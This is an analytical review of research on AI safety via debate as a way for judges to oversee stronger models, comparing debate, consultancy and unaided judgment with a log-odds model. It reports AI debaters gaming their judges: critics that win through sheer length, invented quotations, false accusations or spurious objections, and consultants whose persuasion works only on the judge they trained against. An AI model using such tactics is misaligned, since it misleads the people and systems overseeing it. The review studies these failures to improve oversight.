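Cancellation could explain much of this. Training makes the solver more persuasive, and if the critic becomes more persuasive at the same rate, the judge should stay about as reliable as before, which is roughly what happened. But a better solver probably makes errors that are harder to spot, so if the judge stays equally reliable, the critic may be helping it more over time. The results don't show which explanation is right.

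Another experiment, which weakened the judge by making it answer in under fifty words without reasoning first, is similarly ambiguous. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped more. The extra exchange could have exposed errors, or the reply could have stopped the critic from benefiting from the last word. In the transcripts, however, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge was easily swayed.

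The debates also worked only with restrictions. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long text. A limit of up to 150 words on critiques prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters trained against current judges will probably learn to exploit them unless something restricts the debaters. They contrast their results with those of Wells and colleagues, whose critic learned to win with spurious objections.

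In a more direct test of whether truth has an advantage, the team used the answer key to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong, but it improved only slowly when trained to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Knowing the truth was evidently not enough to persuade this judge, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to sway or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

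All of this concerned mathematics, where an argument can be wrong whether or not the judge notices. Kenton and colleagues warn that value judgments may be different, because without an objective standard a model judge may have substantially more trouble distinguishing sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments.

### When the judge's errors favour one side

The critic that won by writing at length did so because the judge had a weakness that the critic was better placed to exploit than the solver. It did not cancel the solver's persuasion, and it did not win because it was right. Systematic errors like this can make it easier for one side to win.

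*dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes random mistakes by human judges from systematic ones. A researcher can reduce random mistakes by asking more judges and taking a majority vote, but this doesn't remove systematic errors, because voting strengthens whichever lean the judges already have. Three independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a right majority 64.8% of the time. If something misleads each of them so that they are right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

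Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) that debaters can steer their arguments toward a judge's blind spots, which he treats as a central objection to debate. Carro and colleagues credit a 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues with showing that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Voudouris proposes a jury as a partial remedy. He expects it to help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated and to make matters worse when they share a bias.

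Earlier results fit this account. When Khan and colleagues took a majority vote over repeated verdicts from the same model, accuracy rose by four points in debate and fell slightly in consultancy. We would expect this if a lone advocate's influence is systematic and much of the remaining error in debate is random. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven models discuss a debate before answering. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% when the panel contained different models, and lowered it from 51% to 48% when all seven were copies of one model, although the drop was not statistically significant.

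Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested human judges more directly. They generated debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment by adding misleading early emphasis, logical fallacies, technical jargon or extra length. Because they did this to the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others, they could separate the effects of rhetoric and of being right. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

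The rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that received it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In Liu and colleagues' log-odds analysis, the shift was about 0.35, almost as large as the illustrative truth advantage of 0.4 used earlier. The estimated effects of all four techniques were in the same direction, but none was statistically significant alone.

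The experiment is weaker evidence about refutation than it first appears, because the researchers kept the opponent's speeches unchanged when they rewrote the other side. The opponent therefore couldn't point out any fallacies the rewriting had introduced. Participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. An alert opponent might have undone much of the effect, although the participants who noticed the manipulation may simply be better judges. Ordinary rhetoric may also have a smaller effect, since the researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI models and swayed none the other way.

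A trick also gives neither side a lasting advantage if both can use it. If both debaters add jargon, for example, the effects should roughly cancel. An easy trick produces a net advantage only when the judge's errors favour one answer over the other. The judge's existing beliefs are the clearest case, because only one side can appeal to them. Irving and colleagues worried about a debater who opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, since people tend to assess an argument by whether they like its conclusion. They thought skilled debaters would try to influence this bias, which would help if it is easier to reduce than to amplify and hurt otherwise. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists moral blind spots, limited attention and flawed reasoning among the possible sources of systematic error in human supervision. A blind spot that most judges share on a moral question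 would favour the same answer in every debate about it.

### Why accuracy cannot separate truth from ease

Ease enters the log-odds model in exactly the same place as truth. Let *e* be the ease advantage of the right answer, which is positive if that answer is easier to argue for and negative if the wrong answer is. It splits between the two advocates just as *t* does, so both consultancy results now contain (*t* + *e*)/2 instead of *t*/2, and debate leaves the judge at

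*b* + *t* + *e*.

Only the sum of *t* and *e* appears in any of these results. For a judge with *b* = 0.5, who is right 62.2% of the time unaided, debate has the following effects:

| *t* | *e* | Accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 71.1% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 71.1% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 78.6% |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 57.4% |

In the second row truth has no advantage, but debate looks as good as in the first. In the last row truth has an advantage, yet the judge ends up worse off than without the debate because the wrong answer is much easier to defend.

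Comparing debaters of different skill doesn't separate the two explanations either. Better debaters may be better at exposing errors, exploiting the judge's weaknesses, or both. The rise in accuracy that Khan and colleagues found is strong evidence against pure cancellation on their questions, but accuracy would also rise if the right answers were easier to argue for and skilled debaters made better use of that advantage. The two explanations lead to different results only when the wrong answer is easier to argue for. In that case, accuracy would rise with skill if the advantage of arguing for the truth grew, and fall if the advantage of having the easier side grew.

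With an answer key, a researcher could look for such questions, or balance a question set so that the right answer is the easier one to argue in half of the questions. Averaging the log odds would then cancel out the advantages of ease and leave *t*. Without a key, a researcher can still see which side gains from a debate and by how much, but can't tell from the verdicts alone whether that side had the better case or only the more appealing one.

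## Does debate beat the judge's own unaided answer?

If opposing persuasion only cancels out, judges should be right about as often after a debate as they would be on their own. We can test this by comparing debate with unaided judgment, because only a truth advantage or an ease advantage would put debate ahead. Debate's lead over consultancy isn't a suitable test because it includes the harm done by a lone advocate.

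Debate beat unaided judgment in the experiments of Khan and colleagues, but the debaters could quote a story that the judges couldn't read, so accurate quotations gave the judges new information. Debate faces a harder test when the judge can see everything the debaters can.

### With and without a hidden text

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with the judge's unaided answers on nine sets of two-answer questions, using models that are now outdated. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't. In five, called closed tasks, everyone had the same information, and the questions covered college-level exams, school maths, formal logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth set combined text with images, which everyone could see. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated against itself, and each of four models served as judge, from the small Gemma 7B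 to Gemini Pro 1.5.

| Type of question | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden article | Better | Better for three judges, no better for Gemma 7B |
| Closed | Better | Better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Text and images | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

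As cancellation predicts, debate beat consultancy almost everywhere but reliably beat the judge's own answer only where the debaters could pass on text that the judge lacked. Where they could only argue, the judge did about as well as it would have alone. Even on the tasks with a hidden article, every judge did best when it could read the article itself.

Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges on the closed tasks, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. They conclude that debate helped these two judges slightly or not at all. They say a significant lead over direct answering would be strong evidence for debate, but they didn't find one.

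In their tournament, every debater earned a higher Elo rating when it defended the right answer, particularly on closed tasks. This doesn't by itself show a truth advantage, because the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, could answer many of the questions alone, which gave the right side a lead before anyone had argued. The gap between the two ratings measures *b* + *t*, and it equals *t* only if the judge starts at even odds, as the model judge used by Khan and colleagues nearly did.

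The judges may also have been unable to use good arguments. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on the logic task in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument. Kenton and colleagues suspect that standard training prepares models to answer questions directly but gives them little practice at judging debates. If so, a tie between debate and unaided judgment may reflect the judge's limits more than evenly matched advocates.

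### When the consultant chooses its side

Roger objected in *Open consultancy* that forcing a consultant to defend false answers handicaps the baseline. If debate leads because it cancels out the persuasion of a single consultant, the lead should shrink once the consultant can choose its side, because it will then argue for the wrong answer less often.

The formula for consultancy extends easily to this case. Let *q* be the share of questions on which the consultant picks the right answer, and let *h* and *w* again be the shares of right and wrong consultants that the judge believes. Then

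accuracy = *qh* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*).

In the earlier example with *b* = 0.5, *p* = 1.5 and *t* = 0, the judge believes 88.1% of right consultants and 73.1% of wrong ones. The judge's accuracy is 57.5% with assigned consultancy (*q* = 0.5) and 62.2% with debate. Open consultancy beats debate when the consultant picks the right answer more than 58% of the time. At *q* = 0.84, accuracy with open consultancy reaches 78%, while debate stays at 62.2%.

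A truth advantage of 0.4 raises the break-even point only to 68%. So debate can lose to open consultancy even when truth wins debates, because a judge can do well by trusting a consultant that is usually right. A win for debate over open consultancy is more informative, because debate has to make up for the consultant's accuracy.

In the study by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant preferred the right answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of those with images. Debate lost its lead when compared with open consultancy, and judges did better with open consultancy on the questions with a hidden article. On the other tasks, weaker judges also did better with open consultancy, while the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods.

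The judges were about as likely to believe an open consultant when it was wrong as when it was right, so their scrutiny added nothing. If consultants are right 84% of the time (*q* = 0.84), a judge who believes 90% of them regardless of merit is right 77% of the time, and one who believes all of them is right 84% of the time.

Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage for debate in oversight. Judges were right much more often after a debate than after an open consultancy when the model preferred a wrong answer, and slightly less often when it preferred the right one. Kenton and colleagues argue that debate is therefore less likely to reward a model for its mistakes. That benefit is real, but cancellation would produce it too. In the example, an opponent who merely cancels the consultant's influence raises accuracy from 26.9% to 62.2% when the consultant is wrong and lowers it from 88.1%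 to 62.2% when the consultant is right.

However, these results don't settle whether Roger's proposal would work, because nobody trained the consultant to be convincing. Kenton and colleagues reused their assigned consultancies, keeping only those where the assigned side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. A consultant trained to convince might learn to prefer whichever answer is easier to argue.

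### People who started below 50%

People may be better than models at judging debates. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues ran their before-and-after test on human judges, following a design that Rahman and colleagues had used for disputed claims. The questions concerned ten developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and exascale computers. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater made three speeches of up to 100 words, and each participant judged only one session.

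Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 51.25% to 48.75%. The groups were small, with 92 and 80 people, so the percentages correspond to the following counts:

| | Judges | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 38 | 53 | 19 | 4 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 41 | 39 | 16 | 18 |

Judges who start below 50% provide a sharp test of the two explanations. If opposing persuasion only cancelled out, the debate group would stay at about 41%. It would rise above 50% only if the right answer had a net advantage. The debate group's rise has a p-value of 0.028 after correction for multiple comparisons, so these judges very probably didn't just keep their original lean.

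But the judges might merely have become unsure. Someone who reads two confident cases full of unfamiliar facts may drop their first impression and pick an answer at random. If every judge did this, accuracy would be expected to rise from 41.3% to 50%, or 46 right answers out of 92, even if arguing for the truth gave a debater no advantage. The judges gave 53 right answers (57.6%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%, so the final score alone can't exclude this explanation.

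The reversals count against the idea that judges changed their minds at random. Of the 54 judges who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched, compared with 4 of the 38 who began with the right one. If the 23 switches had been random, a split at least this favourable to the truth would have happened about once in 70 times. But the judges who began with the right answer may have had firmer reasons and been less willing to guess.

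Mean confidence also rose in debate, from 58 to 68 out of 100, which would be surprising if debate had made judges unsure. But it rose more in consultancy, from 57 to 73, with no gain in accuracy, so rising confidence isn't a reliable sign that judges have learned anything.

Two more groups give better evidence because they started near 50%, so they couldn't improve just by becoming unsure. Carro and colleagues had these participants read debates and then discuss them with people or AI models, but recorded their answers before the discussion began. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one group of 127 and from 50.5% to 54.3% in another of 105. Neither rise was significant after correction. Combined with the earlier group, participants gave 157 right answers out of 324 before the debates (48.5%) and 190 afterwards (58.6%). The interval around 58.6% is roughly 53% to 64%, which excludes chance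 if the judgments were independent.

The combined gain of ten points is also more believable than the 16-point gain in the smallest group. That group started at 41.3%, while every other group started between 50% and 52%. Some of its low start was probably bad luck, which would have faded if people had answered again without reading any arguments. No group did this, so nobody can say how much.

Carro and colleagues also checked beforehand whether people held a correct general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft have existed. In the original debate group, those with the correct belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%, and those with the wrong belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. If debate had only made people unsure, the figure for those with the correct belief should have fallen toward 50%.

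A small extension of the model allows for both effects. Suppose debate multiplies the judge's starting lean *b* by *k* and adds a truth advantage *t*, leaving the judge at *kb* + *t*. Under pure cancellation, *k* is 1 and *t* is 0. If judges only become unsure, both are 0. The four percentages give *k* ≈ 0.58 and *t* ≈ 0.58, so debate seems to have both weakened people's first impressions and moved them toward the truth. These values are rough because each subgroup had fewer than 50 people, and *t* still includes any ease advantage.

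The gain probably came largely from facts the debaters supplied. In one debate, the right statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, constraining an existing market. The wrong one was that it funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. The debater defending the right statement could cite Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, while the opponent had to insist that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft for commercial use. These judges had no hidden text to learn about, but the debaters knew things the judges didn't, so the result resembles the hidden-article tasks more than the closed ones.

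### Model judges in the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to AI models as well, and the results were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, six of the models performed as follows:

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
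| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly on their own, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, the smallest, fell to roughly chance, as we would expect if debate made it unsure.

A judge's accuracy can fall as Claude Sonnet 4's did even if the wrong side has no advantage and the arguments cancel out on average. Suppose *t* is zero and each advocate's push varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 1 in log odds. A judge who starts at 85.3% accuracy would then end at about 79%, because a judge who is usually right loses more accuracy from pushes toward the wrong answer than they gain from pushes toward the right one.

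The researchers also instructed models to hold a correct or an incorrect general belief before judging. With Claude Sonnet 4, the results closely match the cancellation model. Consultancy moved both groups toward 50%, from 92% to 75% for judges given the correct belief and from 11% to 21% for judges given the wrong one. Debate left both groups close to where they began, moving the first from 91.4% to 93.4% and the second from 13.1% to 8.1%, and neither change was significant.

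Other models responded differently to the same instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% overall, and from 3.5% to 20.2% when it was given the wrong belief. GPT-4o also improved significantly, by seven points. The instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so Carro and colleagues caution that some of the differences may reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

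They suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between debater and judge is moderate, because a judge close to the debater's level has little to learn and a very weak one can't evaluate what it reads. They call this interpretation tentative because they didn't vary the gap systematically and because people differ from models in more than ability.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

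In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues looked for a more precise condition. The baseline in their coding and logic experiments was open consultancy, so the consultant never had to defend an answer it considered wrong. The same model played both solver and critic, and the judge could see the problem and the solution.

Debate beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. The scores are macro-F1, which more even-handed verdicts can raise slightly without better judgment.

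| Debater | Judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (p = 0.23) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) |

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often, so the critic gave them useful information even compared with a baseline that Roger's objection doesn't apply to.

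Debate helped only where the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who saw the solution without any arguments. In all five pairings, the debater model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but that wasn't enough for debate to help.

The judge also had to check the critic's claims. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a programming problem about building a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposed program rejected a request only if *s* was below *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge derived it independently, tested *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, and rejected the program.

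In a second case, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when *n* was 0. The judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that the program didn't contain. This judge was gpt-oss-20B, from one of the two pairings where debate didn't help. It verified claims in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but in only 31% in debate. In the three pairings where debate helped, that share was at least 91% in debate.

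Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. The judges benefited from an independent check of the answer, and the later exchange between advocates added almost nothing. The size of the gain also depended on the prompt. Under a simpler prompt, the lead in the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points, partly because the original prompt had encouraged scepticism, which made the judge reject too many right answers in consultancy. Because there were only five pairings, the proposed condition is still a hypothesis, though it fits the data so far.

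In an earlier study, Elasky and Nakasako found nearly the opposite. They tested weaker models on coding and visual logic problems, with GPT-5-nano judging GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-4B judging Qwen3-8B. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and did better in one. Judges who saw only the proposed solutions, without any arguments, did as well as or better than judges in debate or consultancy in nearly every condition.

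The worst results came from coding debates in which the two GPT-5-mini debaters each defended their own solution. The judge accepted 90% of wrong solutions after a debate, compared with 39% after consultancy and 30% without arguments. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after a debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako think the judge saw two confident debaters answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right.

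The two studies' results are compatible, because Qwen3-4B was a judge in both and benefited in neither, and the later study's gains came from more capable judges that checked the critic's claims. The earlier study's only win for debate also fits this explanation. On logic problems with a single proposed solution, choosing the best of four speeches raised accuracy in debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On these problems, better arguments helped the judge only when someone could contest them. On single-solution coding problems, though, the same selection favoured consultancy by about two points.

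The debates between two solutions also violated cancellation's assumption that one debater succeeds only if the other fails. The judge could accept both solutions or neither, so the debaters' arguments for acceptance could add up instead of canceling out. Experiments with assigned sides avoid this by always including exactly one right answer, but a judge outside those experiments may have to choose between two bad proposals.

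## Can one-sided results predict the debate verdict?

Comparing debate with unaided judgment shows whether debate moved judges toward the right answer, but not why. The right side may have had the better case, which judges would have favoured just as much if they had heard each case separately, or the exchange may have exposed something that neither case revealed alone. Consultancy results help distinguish these explanations because they show how each case affects judges' answers when nobody argues against it.

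### The additive test

The test needs four measurements of the judges' accuracy, each converted to log odds: *u* for unaided judgment, *r* after a consultant who is right, *w* after a consultant who is wrong, and *d* after a debate. The two consultants move judges by *r* − *u* and *w* − *u*, and the second number is normally negative. Adding them gives

*S* = (*r* − *u*) + (*w* − *u*).

If a debate only combines the two movements, it should leave judges at *u* + *S*. In the log-odds model, the push cancels out of *S*, leaving only the net advantage of the right answer.

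| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| *S* is near zero and *d* is near *u* | Opposing persuasion cancels |
| *S* is not zero and *d* is near *u* + *S* | One side has a net advantage, and the contest adds nothing to it |
| *d* is well above *u* + *S* | The contest itself helps the right side, for example through refutation |

Suppose judges are right 60% of the time unaided, 85% after a consultant argues for the right answer, and 35% after one argues for the wrong answer. In percentage points the two movements are +25 and −25, which cancel exactly. In log odds they are +1.33 and −1.02, so *S* is +0.30 and the test predicts 67% accuracy in debate. If judges in debates actually reach 75%, the contest has added about 0.39 in log odds. The result therefore depends heavily on the scale. Log odds are a reasonable choice, but nobody has established that judges combine arguments by adding them on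 that scale.

Khan objected to Roger that the truth advantage may be larger in debate than in consultancy. The additive test quantifies this objection as the distance between *d* and *u* + *S*. The test can't separate truth from ease, since *S* contains both. But even on a question with no known answer, a researcher could label the two sides A and B and use the test to find which has the net advantage.

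The test also assumes that judges keep their first impressions while they listen. In Carro and colleagues' debates, those impressions seemed to lose about two-fifths of their strength. If a lone consultant has the same effect, *S* counts that loss twice, once for each consultant, but a debate may cause it only once. For a judge who starts at 0.5, debate would then exceed the prediction by about 0.2 even if the contest contributed nothing.

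### Debate in stages

In 2024, Arnesen, Rein and Michael broke debate's lead over consultancy into stages in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small, now outdated model from Meta, to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on verdicts from earlier experiments, because the original gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with consultants 72% of the time. Each advocate made two speeches. Debaters wrote the first without seeing their opponent's and could respond in the second.

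The judge's average accuracy on 433 questions, across all stages of the advocates' training, was as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy | What changes at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 68% | |
| Averaged consultancy | 72% | Both cases count toward the verdict |
| Paired monologues | 75% | The judge can compare the cases directly |
| Debate | 77% | The advocates can reply, and they trained against opponents |

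Averaging the judge's probabilities after each consultancy cancels persuasion that is equally strong on both sides, but still reflects any difference between them. Suppose the judge gives answer A 80% after hearing A's consultant and gives answer B 80% after hearing B's, leaving 20% for A. The average for A is (80 + 20)/2 = 50%. Now suppose B's consultant found only weak quotations and persuaded the judge to 60%. The average for A is then (80 + 40)/2 = 60%, so the side with the stronger evidence wins.

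The gain from averaging can come only from questions on which the judge believed both consultants or neither. Ordinary consultancy is right exactly half the time on those questions, while averaging picks the side with the stronger case. In the log-odds model, the averaged verdict is right whenever 2*b* + *t* is positive, however large the push is. A judge who can't read the story should start near even odds, so *b* is about zero, and under pure cancellation averaged consultancy would score about 50%. It scored 72%, so the right side had a net advantage even though the consultants hadn't debated each other.

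The four points gained by averaging therefore can't all count as protection from persuasion. Nor was this judge especially gullible, since it sided with the consultants in 36% of sessions before the consultants' final training and 50% afterwards. Arnesen and colleagues attribute a sizeable part of debate's lead to differences in the strength of the evidence, which the judge could use once both cases counted.

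The three points gained from paired monologues come from seeing the cases together. For instance, a claim without a quotation looks weaker next to one with a quotation.

Seven of debate's nine points over consultancy appeared without any contact between the advocates. Replying to an opponent may explain the other two, but so may training. All three forms of consultancy used a model trained to persuade alone, while the debaters were trained to beat an opponent. The researchers also trained models for debates with one speech each and no replies, and the judge was just as accurate. They conclude that refutation did not yet play a noticeable part in the verdicts.

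### What the advocates learned in training

Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four points, although the researchers never rewarded the debaters for accurate verdicts. During that training, a debater's estimated chance of beating an average opponent from the experiment rose from 31% to 67%. Consultants also became more persuasive with training, but the judge's accuracy with them did not improve.

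By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this drop was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated their first. The researchers then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, a judge that neither had trained against. The correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. Part of what the consultants learned seems to have worked only on the judge they trained against.

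An opponent can therefore improve the arguments during training even if the replies make little difference to any single verdict. So the additive test should use the same advocates in both conditions. If the consultants trained alone and the debaters trained against each other, a debate result above *u* + *S* may show only that the debaters had learned to argue better.

Arnesen and colleagues also sorted the questions by difficulty, by asking an early version of the debater which answer it would rather defend. It chose the right answer on 66% of questions, which they called easy, and the wrong one on the rest.

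| Condition | Model preferred the right answer | Model preferred the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Averaged consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Paired monologues | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

If the model preferred whichever answer was easier to argue, these results allow a rough estimate of how much truth and ease each help a debater. The debate figures are 1.55 and 0.65 in log odds. Assuming that the judge starts at even odds and that ease is equally strong in both groups, the truth advantage is about 1.10 and the ease advantage about 0.45, so ease would matter a good deal, but less than truth. However, the model's preference is a crude guide to ease, because a small model may prefer the wrong answer after misreading the story, even if that answer is no easier to defend. In that case, the estimate overstates the truth advantage.

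### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Judges of a hidden story have no prior opinion about it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* comes closer to policy disputes because it covers a subject on which people already disagreed. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans and recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. The answers came from experts who had checked the claims against journal articles.

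GPT-4o played both debaters and the consultant, over three rounds in which the judge could ask questions. The advocates could cite web sources, but the judges saw only what the advocates wrote. Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
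|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 283 (63.2%) | 314 (70.1%) | 74 | 43 |
| Consultancy | 448 | 275 (61.4%) | 269 (60.0%) | 79 | 85 |

Judges corrected about as many mistakes in consultancy as in debate. Debate led by ten points because judges abandoned right answers half as often. Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern at every level of initial confidence. Among judges who began with the right answer and low confidence, 41% abandoned it in consultancy and 12% in debate. Among those who began with the right answer and the highest confidence, the figures were 27% and 13%.

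An opponent who only offset the other advocate's persuasion would also prevent harmful reversals, but would prevent beneficial ones as well. The 74 corrections, compared with 43 new mistakes, are therefore evidence against pure cancellation. Becoming unsure can't explain the gain either, because these judges began above 50%. But no group answered twice without hearing arguments, so some of the gain could come from thinking about the claim for another ten minutes.

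Debate also improved the judges' confidence ratings, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

Consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% but raised sceptical judges' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by about seven points, to 71.1% and 69.0% respectively. Its lead over consultancy was 15 points for mainstream judges and under five for sceptical judges, and the smaller lead was not significant (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues also tested whether the effect of debate depended on belief, but the result was not significant (p = 0.13).

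The comparison is also weakened because the debates came after the consultancies, and the researchers invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more experienced and probably more careful. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than those in consultancy, but careful people may still learn more from the arguments.

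### Running the test on the COVID-19 data

Rahman and colleagues did not run the additive test, but they break down their consultancy results by whether the consultant was right and whether the judge agreed with the consultant at the start. Combining those groups gives the one-sided effects. The shifts and predictions below are new calculations from their published figures.

| | Sessions | Right before | Right after | Shift in log odds |
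|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant right | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% | +1.17 |
| Consultant wrong | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% | −0.96 |
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% | +0.31 |

The two consultancy shifts add up to +0.21. From a starting point of 63.2%, the test predicts that 67.9% of judges will be right after a debate, and 70.1% were. The observed figure has a standard error of at least two percentage points, so debate did about as well as the one-sided results predict, with no sign that the contest between debaters added much.

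But the prediction is very uncertain, because *S* combines the sampling errors of two conditions. Its standard error is about 0.26, so its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.30 to +0.73, which corresponds to a predicted debate accuracy between 56% and 78%. The one-sided results alone are compatible with pure cancellation, a large advantage for the right answer or a moderate advantage for the wrong one. Debate's own shift of +0.31, with a standard error of only 0.11, is better evidence that the right side had an advantage. The additive test could add an estimate of the contest's effect, but here that estimate is +0.10 with a standard error of 0.28.

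Even these errors are too small, because they are calculated as if every session were independent. Judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates each. A judge who distrusts AI systems, for instance, would affect all of their results in the same direction.

A subtler problem is that the calculation pools 448 sessions on 121 claims as if every judge had started with the same lean. This can produce a positive sum even when the arguments cancel perfectly. Suppose half of the claims are easy, with a starting lean of 2, and half are misleading, with a lean of −0.5. Suppose also that the push is 1.5 and the truth advantage is zero.

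| | Easy claims | Misleading claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 88.1% | 37.8% | 62.9% |
| Consultant right | 97.1% | 73.1% | 85.1% |
| Consultant wrong | 62.2% | 11.9% | 37.1% |
| Debate | 88.1% | 37.8% | 62.9% |

For each type of claim, the shifts are exactly +1.5 and −1.5, but in the pooled column they are +1.21 and −1.06, which add up to +0.16. This imaginary data set looks a lot like the real consultancy results, and its sum is most of their 0.21. So the positive sum in the real results may come entirely from mixing easy and misleading claims. Mixing does not explain the observed rise in accuracy under debate, because pure cancellation would have left the pooled accuracy at 62.9%.

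A researcher could avoid the problem by calculating the shifts separately for each claim, or by averaging the log odds of individual judges' stated probabilities. Either method requires many more sessions per claim than this experiment had.

Splitting the judges by belief shows how fragile the pooled agreement is:

| Judges | Sum of one-sided shifts | Predicted for debate | Observed in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
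| Mainstream | −0.19 | 59.7% | 71.1% |
| Sceptical | +0.63 | 75.3% | 69.0% |

Debate did 11 points better than predicted with mainstream judges and six points worse with sceptical ones, so the two misses largely offset each other in the pooled result. With about half the data in each group, neither miss is statistically significant. If the mainstream result held up in a larger experiment, it would be the clearest sign yet that debate does something that separate one-sided arguments can't. Mainstream judges were easily misled by a lone consultant: consultants arguing for the wrong answer talked 46 of 76 of them out of a right answer, compared with 25 of 64 sceptical judges. An opponent may have helped mainstream judges most by answering the particular claims that had misled them.

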